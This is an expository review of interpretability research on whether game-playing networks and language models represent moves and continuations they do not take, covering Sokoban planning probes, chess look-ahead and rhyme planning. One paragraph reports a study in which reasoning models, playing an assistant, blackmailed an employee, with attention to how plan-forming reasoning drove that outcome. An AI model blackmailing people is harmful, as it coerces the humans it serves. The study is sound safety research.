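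The method starts with a base path, the answer the model gives when it always writes its most probable next token. For each position in that path, the method lists up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%, including the one the model wrote. It then appends each token to the preceding text and samples 30 continuations. A second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation.

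Suppose the agent at the junction has written "The better corridor is the", and the next token is "left" with probability 0.72 or "right" with probability 0.18. Every other token has a probability below 0.05, so the tester drops them and divides the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.90. This gives weights of 0.8 for "left" and 0.2 for "right".

| Next token | Weight | Runs that end in a left turn | Runs that end in a right turn |
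|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 0.8 | 27 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| "right" | 0.2 | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Each row gives an outcome distribution for one token, written o(t,w) for token w at position t. These are 0.9 and 0.1 for "left", and 0.2 and 0.8 for "right". The outcome distribution for the position is their weighted average,

o(t) = Σ_w p(w) · o(t,w).

A left turn gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and a right turn gets 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. (Bigelow and colleagues also weight each continuation by its own probability. Random sampling already produces likely continuations more often, so the plain fractions used here are the safer choice.)

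Doing this at every position gives a series of distributions, and a fork should appear as a sudden jump. To find jumps, Bigelow and colleagues reduce each distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start. A statistical model then splits the series into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates how probable a break is at each token. They accept that a series has a break if the data favour at least one break over none by more than nine to one. Using one number loses some information. If an agent with three equally likely actions becomes certain of the first and then switches to the second, the distance from the start is the same before and after the switch.

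Change-point detection also depends on what the model actually wrote. In the example, the base path continues with "left", so the next position will show about 0.9 and 0.1, a modest change from 0.76 and 0.24. Yet "right" would have reversed the odds. A second analysis therefore compares the rows of the table directly. The distance between them is √(0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.99, well above the threshold of 0.6 that Bigelow and colleagues use, so they would count "right" as a fork that the agent had a 0.2 chance of taking. The chance of passing this position without forking is 0.8, and with two more forks like it the chance falls to 0.51. (The formula printed in the paper takes one minus the product of the forking probabilities, which would rise along the answer. The falling curves it describes fit the usual product of survival chances.)

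The experiments tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now long superseded, on seven tasks with about 30 questions each. The share of answers with at least one change point ranged from 0% on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task that required joining the last letters of names. In one answer about films, the correct actress, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia". From there, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Some forks occurred at an opening bracket. The average chance of finishing an answer without a fork was between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the task.

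Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks at such unexpected places may mean the model decides on its answer as it writes, without planning it. The counts can't confirm this, because a model could represent both endings while random sampling determines which one it writes. To test for that, one would have to try predicting the outcome distribution from the model's activations.

The method requires the model to generate a lot of text. For an answer of 200 tokens, with 1.5 qualifying tokens per position, 30 continuations each and an average of 100 tokens left to write, the model has to produce 900,000 tokens. In practice, each answer took about a million tokens, which cost $2. Reasoning models would need more, because they write far longer texts than GPT-3.5 did.

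### Fewer samples, and agents

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to reduce the computation required. They generated 1.77 billion tokens with two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, taking 200 samples for each qualifying token. With this many samples, the outcome curves were smooth except at a few forks, so most of the jitter in analyses with fewer samples is sampling noise. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. In the worked example, 30 samples per token leave a standard error of about 0.05 on the value of 0.76, and 1,000 would reduce it to 0.008.

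Neighbouring positions mostly repeat the same information, so the method that needs less sampling first detects the likely breaks, then averages the counts of nearby positions within each stretch between breaks. With 30 samples at every fourth token, this was as good as taking up to 3.3 times as many samples, but with 100 samples it brought no improvement.

The savings are smallest where a tester most needs accuracy. For the largest forks, the smoothed curve was slightly worse than the raw one, and sampling at intervals of 16 tokens or more in effect missed forks. On the development questions, the stated 90% error ranges contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time. According to the paper, an LLM agent did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction, which is a reason to rerun the published code before relying on the figures.

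*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies resampling in a setting closer to an agent's. Four reasoning models played an assistant that could blackmail an employee. For each model, the researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from every sentence of the reasoning. A language model sorted the endings into six kinds of action, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. Sentences that formed a plan affected the ending more than sentences about self-preservation, which had almost no effect. This method gives the distribution over actions that a tester needs, but each run ends with a single response. In a longer task, every continuation would also need its own restored copy of the environment.

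### Actions with almost no probability

All three measurements miss actions that the agent almost never takes. An action with a probability of 0.001 has a 97% chance of not appearing in 30 runs, and Forking Paths Analysis leaves out tokens with a probability below 5%. Li and colleagues skip decisions where the agent is nearly certain, which is sensible for training but would remove many of the cases that a tester cares about.

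An agent can represent an action even when it is very unlikely to take it. Suppose the agent stores values of 6 for "left" and 2 for "right", divides them by a setting T, and applies the softmax formula. The probability of "right" is then 1 / (1 + e^(4/T)). With T = 1 this is 0.018, and with T = 0.25 it is about one in nine million. The agent compares the same two values in both cases. A purely habitual agent could choose "right" just as rarely, so behaviour alone can't show whether the stored values exist.

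### Alternatives written on request

Some scaffolds have the model write out alternatives, which might seem an easier way to establish which actions were open to it. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns rules about its environment and uses them to predict what candidate actions would do. The agent draws up the candidates without consulting those rules, and the predictions can then change which one it takes.

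The published prompts show where the candidate actions come from. The language model first drafts an action. In two of the four test environments, a separate call gives the model this draft and asks for a small set of different actions that cover useful possibilities. In the other two, ordinary code generates the alternatives by combining permitted commands with objects the agent has already seen.

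The complete system, including the scaffold, does represent these alternatives and can act on them. But a list written after the draft shows only what the model produced when asked. While drafting, the model may have considered none of those actions, or considered others that it left off the list. The system's success rates don't show what the model considered either. On a set of household tasks, EvoBelief with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 66% of the time, against 43% for a version that couldn't use learned rules. Both versions compared candidate actions, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of listing them. To find out whether the model represented an alternative while drafting, a tester would have to examine activations from the drafting call, before the request for a list.

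## Reading rejected moves in game-playing networks

Researchers have looked most closely for representations of unchosen actions in small networks that play puzzles and board games. The rules determine which moves are available, a computer can check where each one leads, and researchers can rerun a position as often as they like. In the best-studied network, they can read a plan as it forms, see parts of it disappear, and insert a different one.

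### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in this research have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, and the only actions are up, down, left and right. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it loses 0.1 for each step.

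The agent is a neural network called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates them mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The network runs through the three layers three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick. During training it received only the board and the rewards, without a model of the rules or a search procedure, so it counts as model-free.

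Guez and colleagues argued that the network planned anyway. It solved levels with more boxes than it had seen in training, and it solved more levels when it had to stand still for a few steps before moving. But a network with complicated rules of thumb might also benefit from extra time, so this behaviour doesn't settle whether it planned.

### Reading the plan from single squares

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to check whether the network represents what a plan would have to contain. They then observed how these representations developed before the agent moved, and changed them to see whether the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

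For each square, one probe reads the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and another reads the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both can also output "never". Each probe uses only the 32 activations at that square and has just 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible outputs. When drawn as arrows on the board, the outputs usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

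Boxes never reach most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which is high for a class only if the probe identifies most of the squares in that class and is usually right when it predicts it. The figures below average their results over the five classes and use the best layer for each activation probe. The comparison probes take the board as input instead of the activations.

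| What the probe receives | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push off the square |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations at one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Activations at 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The first comparison is easy to beat because a single square of the board shows little more than whether it holds a wall, a box or a target. The 3 × 3 version is more informative, but still much less so than the activations at one square. Those activations must therefore contain information about what will happen at that square that can't be inferred from its immediate surroundings.

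But these scores provide little information about rejected moves. The labels come from what the agent went on to do, so if the network represented a push and then rejected it, a probe that correctly detects that push is marked wrong. Evidence about rejected moves has to come from these apparent errors.

### Plans that the agent dropped

In one level that Bush and colleagues built by hand, the shortest route for the upper-left box runs down a corridor to the central target. After the first tick, the decoded arrows follow this route. But a box in the corridor would block it, and the agent then couldn't get behind that box to push it along or reach another box beyond. Over the next few ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappear and a longer route replaces them.

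In another level, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks. The upper-left box can't reach any other target. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the arrows from the other box change to lead somewhere else.

These early arrows could be dropped plans or mistakes by the probe. Random mistakes would seldom join up into a route from a box to a target, and they wouldn't tend to vanish when the route turns out to be impossible. But Bush and colleagues chose the examples and designed the levels to make plans easy to see, so the examples show that the network can represent a route it doesn't take, but not how often it does so in ordinary levels.

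Another experiment used levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor. A second target was at the entrance, with a box beside it and the agent next to that box. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no idle steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded plan at first contained the blocking push. A path then grew backward from the far end, and the push disappeared from the plan once this path reached the entrance.

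The delays alone would be weak evidence of planning. Information in this network mostly travels from square to square, so almost any method of detecting the far box would take longer in a longer corridor. The decoded paths are stronger evidence, because a particular bad move appears in them at first and later disappears.

The network's plans also do not always match the available moves. On boards with no player, where no action could have any effect, the probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers removed a wall partway through a level to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five published examples. In the other two, the plan still followed the old route, and the probes never detected the shorter one even though it was available to the agent.

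### Writing in another route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on these representations by steering it with the probes' vectors. For example, adding the vector for "down" to the 32 numbers at a square makes the network represent that square more strongly as "down".

They applied this to 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long path to the boxes, and to 200 where it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for a direction of movement to the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

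| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors matter for judging these numbers because they often sent the agent the long way too. Their results for the agent's path had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so a test with only one random vector could easily have been misleading. Success fell when the researchers left out the "never" vectors, especially for the agent's path, so part of the effect comes from suppressing the route the agent preferred.

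The experiment gives strong evidence that the agent acts on what these vectors encode. It doesn't show that the network already represented the long route, because the researchers themselves added the route's first step to the activations. To find out whether an agent already represents an alternative, researchers have to read its activations before changing them.

Bush and colleagues also intervened in 200 levels that the agent always failed unless it first stood still for a few steps, which gave it more time to compute. Writing in the correct early move let it solve such levels without the pause. The vectors can therefore improve the agent's play as well as worsen it, which is hard to explain if they merely disrupt the agent.

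### Fifty steps ahead, with time to think

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), a separate group, trained their own DRC and tested it on harder levels, where pushing each box to the nearest target fails. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they report that their box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The probe's overall F1 score was 0.86.

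They also used a more careful intervention. If h is the activations, p the probe's vector for a direction and α the reading they want, they replace h with

h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

This is the smallest change that raises the reading to α, and it changes nothing if the reading is already α or higher. With α = 30, for example, a reading of 4 goes up by 26. They also set the readings for the other directions to zero.

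Across 24,000 data points, the intervention changed the box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. The rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap. Once they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

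The probe for the agent's own path predicted fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.72, but intervening with it changed the agent's move only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% under the more generous count. Testing only its predictions would have made this probe look almost as good as the one for boxes.

The same paper investigates why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these cycles, mostly starting within the first five steps of a level, and argue that they give the network time to compute.

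The evidence for this is good. The decoded plan had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matching times elsewhere. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. Making the agent stand still for six steps before it moved removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced individual cycles with the same number of idle steps, the agent made the same moves afterward as it had after the cycle, for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

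Pacing resembles the behavior of the rats that paused at a choice point and looked both ways. Testers can also use it to decide when to record, because a plan that is still changing is more likely to contain routes the agent will later drop.

It was still unclear whether the DRC holds two such routes at once. In this 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues saw one plan replace another, but they did not find two plans present at the same time or any comparison of the plans' values. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best.

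### How a route grows and gives way

Members of the same group then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which changes that picture. They read the plan directly from the network's hidden state, without probes. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a different channel, and each channel has one number for every square on the board. The three layers have 96 channels in total, of which 59 are path channels. For instance, a high number at a square in a "box-down" channel means that a box on that square will get pushed down.

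When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't account for the whole difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

The network builds paths with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new number from the numbers around it. Some kernels start a path at each box and each target. Others extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two meet. Another set lets a path turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The kernels that extend paths straight ahead have larger weights than the turning kernels, so paths tend to go straight until something stops them.

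The network puts negative numbers into the path channels at walls and other obstacles. The kernels that extend a path also carry these negative numbers back along it, erasing the path from the blocked end. Together the kernels encode where a push moves a box and which pushes are impossible, so they amount to part of a world model. Researchers can identify these weights and observe their effects, whereas the theorem of Richens and colleagues shows only that such a model must be recoverable from a capable agent's choices.

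Taufeeque and colleagues examine one 20 × 20 level in detail. The path growing backward from the target reaches a fork, where it can continue straight up or turn to the side. Because the path grows backward, the upward branch appears in the "box-down" channel and the sideways branch in the "box-right" channel. The straight kernels are stronger, so the path continues upward and the sideways branch stays suppressed.

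The upward branch then hits a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall. A strong negative number appears there and spreads back along the branch toward the fork. As the upward branch weakens, the sideways one becomes active and grows until it meets the path coming from the box. By step 28 the decoded plan is correct.

To check that the negative number caused this, the researchers made it positive. The bad branch then remained, and the network tried to join the two paths through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at places where a plan had faded next to a negative number. Making the number positive prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in channels for moves more than about ten steps away, but only 48.9% in channels for nearer moves, where negative numbers also have other uses.

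### Two routes at once

In another level, a box has two equally good routes to its target: down then right, or right then down. On the first step, the path channels show both routes with nearly equal strength. Channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so a small difference in strength grows until only one direction remains.

This can happen quickly. As a made-up example, suppose "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.45, and on each tick the network doubles each number, subtracts the other, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

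| Tick | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the unmodified network, "down" won on the last tick of the second step. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. This is the clearest evidence that the DRC represents an unchosen action, because the rival route was present before the choice and researchers know which connections removed it. The team also found the same kinds of channels and inhibition in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points.

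A tester who recorded only the last tick before the agent moved might find no trace of "right" and conclude that the network had never represented it. A tester could also mistake a planned move for a rejected one, because the network stores moves for the near and the more distant future in separate channels, and the inhibition doesn't affect the distant ones. If one box will move down through a square and another will later move to the right through it, both directions can be active there because both moves are part of the plan.

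The path channels also contain less information about value than one might expect. In another level, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although its six extra squares lowered the score by at least 0.6 points. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

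So the network usually takes short routes because they connect sooner, without comparing the reward each would bring. In terms of the four rows in the T-maze example, the DRC can represent where an unchosen route leads without storing its value. This fits the earlier paper, which failed to find plan values with a probe. A failed value probe is therefore poor evidence that an agent ignored an alternative.

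Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent or an obstacle by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search, to find out whether it looks ahead or only recognises promising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, without representing what comes next.

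The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with one clearly best line of play that is hard to judge without considering later moves. They replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a run on an altered position, and measured how much the network's preference for the correct move fell.

The usual measure of patching's effect on a move is the reduction in its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. If patching lowers the correct move's probability from 0.8 to 0.3, the reduction is about 2.2. Lowering a move's probability from 0.02 to 0.002 gives about 2.3, so the measure can also detect an effect on a move the network would almost never play.

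The square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line. These results are good evidence of look-ahead, but they concern only what follows the move the network preferred. The selection of puzzles adds to this limitation, because positions with one clearly best line are the least likely to have a serious alternative.

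*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the work and reports that the network looks ahead up to seven moves and considers more than one line of play. This bears more directly on unchosen moves, but a probe might read a second line that the network never uses. The evidence would be stronger if patching a square that matters only to the second line changed how the network ranks the first moves of the two lines.

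Cruz found that probes could read the opponent's replies from the network's activations, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network used them. The network may still use them, because patching can miss information that is spread over many parts of a network.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) comes closest to showing a rejected move in chess. It tracks the network's preferences from layer to layer and finds "forgotten" puzzles, where moves that rank first in the middle layers end with almost no probability. A move can rank first there for a superficial reason, such as giving check, so the paper reruns the patching and other tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles. It attributes the forgetting to learned preferences that override look-ahead, even though the look-ahead still works.

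Here the network rejects a good move that its own look-ahead supports, whereas in Sokoban a blocked route disappears because the network has computed that it leads nowhere. An observer who saw only the final probabilities would conclude that the network had missed the move, which would be a serious error in assessing what an agent is able to do.

### Fixed moves, mapped squares and a single game

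The DRC results depend heavily on knowing what to look for. The game has four actions, so Bush and colleagues could list every possible answer before training a probe. No such list exists for an agent that works at a computer terminal. Researchers would have to group its commands, and a poor grouping could hide a representation or seem to reveal one that isn't there.

Researchers also knew where to look, because the DRC stores its plan for a square at or near that square. A probe with 160 weights was therefore enough, although Taufeeque and colleagues had to correct for some channels that were shifted by a square or two. A language model's input text has no comparable map of possible actions, so a tester has to search many layers and positions. The more places the tester tries, the more likely one is to look promising by chance.

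The labels would also need to change. In Sokoban, a solver could list good routes that the agent didn't take, and a tester could check whether a probe detects them more often than equally long routes that don't help solve the puzzle. This would measure the representation of unchosen routes directly, instead of inferring it from a few striking errors. The same test works for other agents only if the tester can find out where their unchosen actions lead.

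Sokoban also rewards planning unusually strongly. A bad push can ruin a level, every level has the same kind of goal, and the boxes and targets are obvious starting points for searching forward or backward. Training puts much less pressure on an agent to represent alternative moves when its first choice is usually good enough. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different network architecture and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

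## Reading unchosen continuations in language models

Each time a language model writes a token, it first computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For example, it might write "left" after giving "left" a probability of 0.72 and "right" 0.18. Every language model therefore represents the alternatives it doesn't write for a single step, and researchers can read them from these probabilities without a probe.

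Those numbers, like the last row of the T-maze table, give the chance that the model writes "right", but not what would follow. Longer continuations that the model could have produced but didn't, such as a route, an answer or a line of verse, are harder to study. Researchers have mostly studied them in models that only write text, without tools or an environment.

The one-step probabilities give some reason to expect that a model also represents longer unchosen continuations. Suppose a puzzle has two correct answers and the training examples use each of them half the time. The model scores best if it gives the first token of each answer a probability of 0.5, so it has to work out how both answers begin. Next-token training can therefore lead a model to work out part of a continuation it won't write, but only as much as it needs to predict the next token.

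### Two correct paths and a decoy

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, built like the smallest version of GPT-3, on puzzles of this kind. The prompt lists connections between numbered nodes in random order, and the model writes a path from node 1 to node 2. In a made-up example, the prompt might be "5 9, 2 8, 1 6, 4 1, 9 2, 7 3, 8 4, 1 5, 6 7". Both 1-4-8-2 and 1-5-9-2 are correct. The path 1-6-7-3 is a decoy that starts at the same node and has the same length but never reaches node 2.

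The model writes one correct path, and the other is the unchosen continuation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether the activations contain information about the unchosen path before the model starts to answer. They had to reduce the data to do this, because the activations they used for a short puzzle contain about 591,360 numbers per prompt (70 tokens × 11 layers × 768 numbers).

They therefore trained a compressor, a network called a VQ-VAE. Its first half converts all these activations into one of 256 codes, and its second half tries to rebuild them from that code alone. The two halves are trained together. The compressor for the prompt is not given labels showing which paths are correct. For short puzzles, a separate compressor assigns each path one of 512 codes.

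The last step is to count how often each prompt code occurs with each path code. Mutual information measures how much knowing one tells you about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. Suppose there are only two prompt codes, each covering half the puzzles, and the unused path goes through node 4 in half of the puzzles and node 5 in the rest. If the codes have nothing to do with the path, each combination makes up 25% of the puzzles and the formula gives 0. If the first code goes with node 4 in 80% of cases and the second with node 5 in 80%, it gives 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. If the match for the decoy is only 60%, the decoy gets 0.03 bits.

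Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report the ratio of these two quantities, which would be between 9 and 10 in this example. A ratio above 1 means the prompt's activations carry more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. They counted only puzzles the model solved, and compared ordinary next-token training with training to predict two tokens ahead.

| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
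|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

Short paths have two nodes between the start and the goal, and long paths have four. All four ratios are above 1. Memory of the list of connections doesn't explain this by itself, because the decoy is also in the prompt and the model would have as much information about one path as about the other. Chance matches in the counts don't explain it either, because they raise both quantities by a similar amount, which pulls the ratio toward 1.

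The drop in the ratio from 7.60 for short puzzles to 1.45 for long ones could partly reflect a change in how it was calculated. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared the prompt's code with a code for the whole path in short puzzles, but in long ones they compared it with each intermediate node separately and averaged the results. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that information about the alternative fades as paths get longer.

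They also suggest that models that solve the task more reliably keep richer information about the alternative. The more accurate model has the higher ratio in both tasks, but that is only two comparisons, and the 1.82 has a standard deviation of 0.27 across training runs.

### How much of the other path is there?

A model could get a ratio above 1 without tracing the unused path from end to end. The goal, node 2, has exactly two connections in every puzzle, one from each correct path. Looking up the goal's neighbors would therefore reveal the last intermediate node of both correct paths and nothing about the decoy.

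The next-token probabilities could supply the first intermediate node, since a model that gives both correct openings a high probability must have identified them. Identifying them takes some search, because the decoy also starts at node 1. In a short puzzle, these two nodes make up the whole unused path. A long puzzle has two more in the middle, and finding those would be better evidence that the model had represented a full branch.

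Another result in the paper fits this explanation. On short puzzles, the prompt's activations carried more information about the second intermediate node the model later wrote than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backward from the goal, as a person might. A harder decoy would connect to both node 1 and node 2 but have a gap in the middle. If the ratio stayed high with that decoy, looking up the goal's neighbours couldn't explain it.

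The compression is also very coarse. The rebuilding error for short puzzles is about 75% of the size of the activations, and 256 codes can carry at most 8 bits, so it is notable that the alternative path shows up at all. A ratio near 1 would have been weak evidence that the activations lacked this information, because the compressor might have discarded it.

### Why they did not use a probe

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had two objections to probes. A probe trained on the correct paths might solve the puzzle itself, and its score also depends on how variable its target is. As an example of the second problem, suppose a probe receives a random number from 1 to 10 and has to predict one of two targets. The first is always 0, and the second equals the number half the time and is 0 otherwise. The first target shares no information with the number and the second shares 1.66 bits, but the probe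 will predict the first perfectly and get the second wrong half the time.

This second objection is weaker in their experiment because they shuffled the node labels. The unused path and the decoy are therefore equally hard to guess, so a comparison using two identical probes could have been fair. The first objection is the better reason for their choice.

Mutual information describes a whole set of puzzles, so unlike a probe, it can't show whether a model represented the other path in a particular puzzle. The 80% match in the example could arise because the activations always carry a weak trace of the unused node. It could also arise because they identify the node reliably in 60% of puzzles and carry no information about it in the other 40%, where the codes still match half the time by chance (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). Both cases give 0.28 bits. The ratio also doesn't show that the information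 affected which path the model wrote.

### Predicting where an answer could still go

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied individual answers from Llama-3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. At each token, they resampled the rest of the answer many times to estimate the distribution of outcomes, a method called Forking Paths Analysis. They then tested whether the model's activations at that token reflect the same distribution.

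In one question, a seller makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the correct answer is a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly but then wrote that it would calculate "the loss", and answered with a 3% loss. The word "loss" shifted most of the probability from the correct answer to the wrong one.

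To steer the model back, Zur and colleagues added to its activations the average difference between activations from 500 answers that ended in "3% profit" and 500 that ended differently. They tried this from every position and sampled ten continuations each time. Steering worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss" and almost never worked afterward. Across positions, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the unsteered model would still reach "3% profit", both on a logarithmic scale.

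So steering worked best before the model had settled on an answer. The evidence is thin, though, because the steering experiments covered only four questions, and the 0.57 comes from one answer to one of them. Successfully steering the model toward an answer also doesn't show that the model had already represented that answer, and the same was true of the routes written into the Sokoban network. And once the text contains the word "loss", the text itself makes the model less likely to answer with a profit, whatever the activations contain.

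The second experiment is more informative because it only reads the activations. Bigelow and colleagues had left open whether a model represents the possible endings or whether random sampling settles the matter as it writes. Zur and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the whole outcome distribution from the activations at one token. They scored it with the KL divergence,

KL = Σ oᵢ ln(oᵢ / qᵢ),

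where oᵢ is the measured probability of answer i and qᵢ is the probe's prediction. A perfect prediction scores 0. If two answers have probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24, a prediction of 0.53 and 0.47 scores 0.11, and a prediction of 0.46 and 0.54 scores 0.19.

| Prediction based on | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Llama's own activations | 0.11 |
| Gemma's activations on the same text | 0.19 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
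| Equal probabilities | 1.53 |

The most important comparison is with Gemma-2 2B, a Google model that read the text Llama had written. The text alone gives a lot of information about how an answer will end. After "we can calculate the loss as follows", any competent reader expects the answer to be a loss. A probe on Llama's activations could therefore succeed just because those activations encode the text. Gemma's activations also encode the text, but not Llama's particular tendencies in continuing it.

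Gemma's activations account for the drop from 0.85 to 0.19, which is about nine tenths of the total improvement. At most the remaining 0.08 comes from something specific to Llama. Without the comparison to Gemma, the probe's success would have looked like strong evidence that Llama represents its possible endings, but most of that success requires only reading the text.

Even the 0.08 may be an overestimate, since Gemma-2 2B is smaller than Llama and may be worse at interpreting the reasoning. A fairer control would be a model at least as good as Llama at this. The probe experiment also used only ten questions, and it tested the probe on other tokens from the answers used to train it. Neighbouring tokens usually have nearly the same outcome distribution, so the result doesn't show that a probe would work on a new question.

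The probe predicts the chance of each final answer, which goes beyond predicting the next token. But the activations could contain these chances without containing any of the steps that would lead to the answers.

### Rhymes prepared in advance

Choosing the final word before starting the second line helps a model write a rhyming couplet. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the best-known experiment on this, by Lindsey and colleagues (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and studied how it came to end the next line with "rabbit". They used a separately trained network that breaks activations into features, patterns that researchers can often label with a word or a concept.

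At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Only one of them can end the line, so the model seems to represent a candidate that it doesn't use. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both features and injected one for "green", the ending changed only when they did this at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

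These results are good evidence that the model planned its ending. They are weaker evidence about the role of "habit", the word it didn't use, because suppressing both features together doesn't isolate the effect of "habit". Suppressing only "rabbit" is a more relevant test, but even if the line then ends in "habit", the model may have found that word only after losing its first choice. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, so either their tool missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

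Later work on open models has produced mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three families at more than ten sizes. Linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and did so better in larger models. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the line break had a clear advantage over later positions only in the largest model. When Ma and Rui patched activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information. In the other models, it was present at the line break but had no detectable effect on the ending.

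Some of what these probes detect may be fairly trivial. The last word of the first line is already in the text and determines which sounds will rhyme. Activations could therefore encode that the next line must rhyme with *night* without encoding "light", "fight" or any other word that would fit.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. To test whether the model also chose the next line's middle words to suit the rhyme, they kept the partial line written under steering, removed the steering, and let the model finish. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the words already written only weakly constrained it to the new one.

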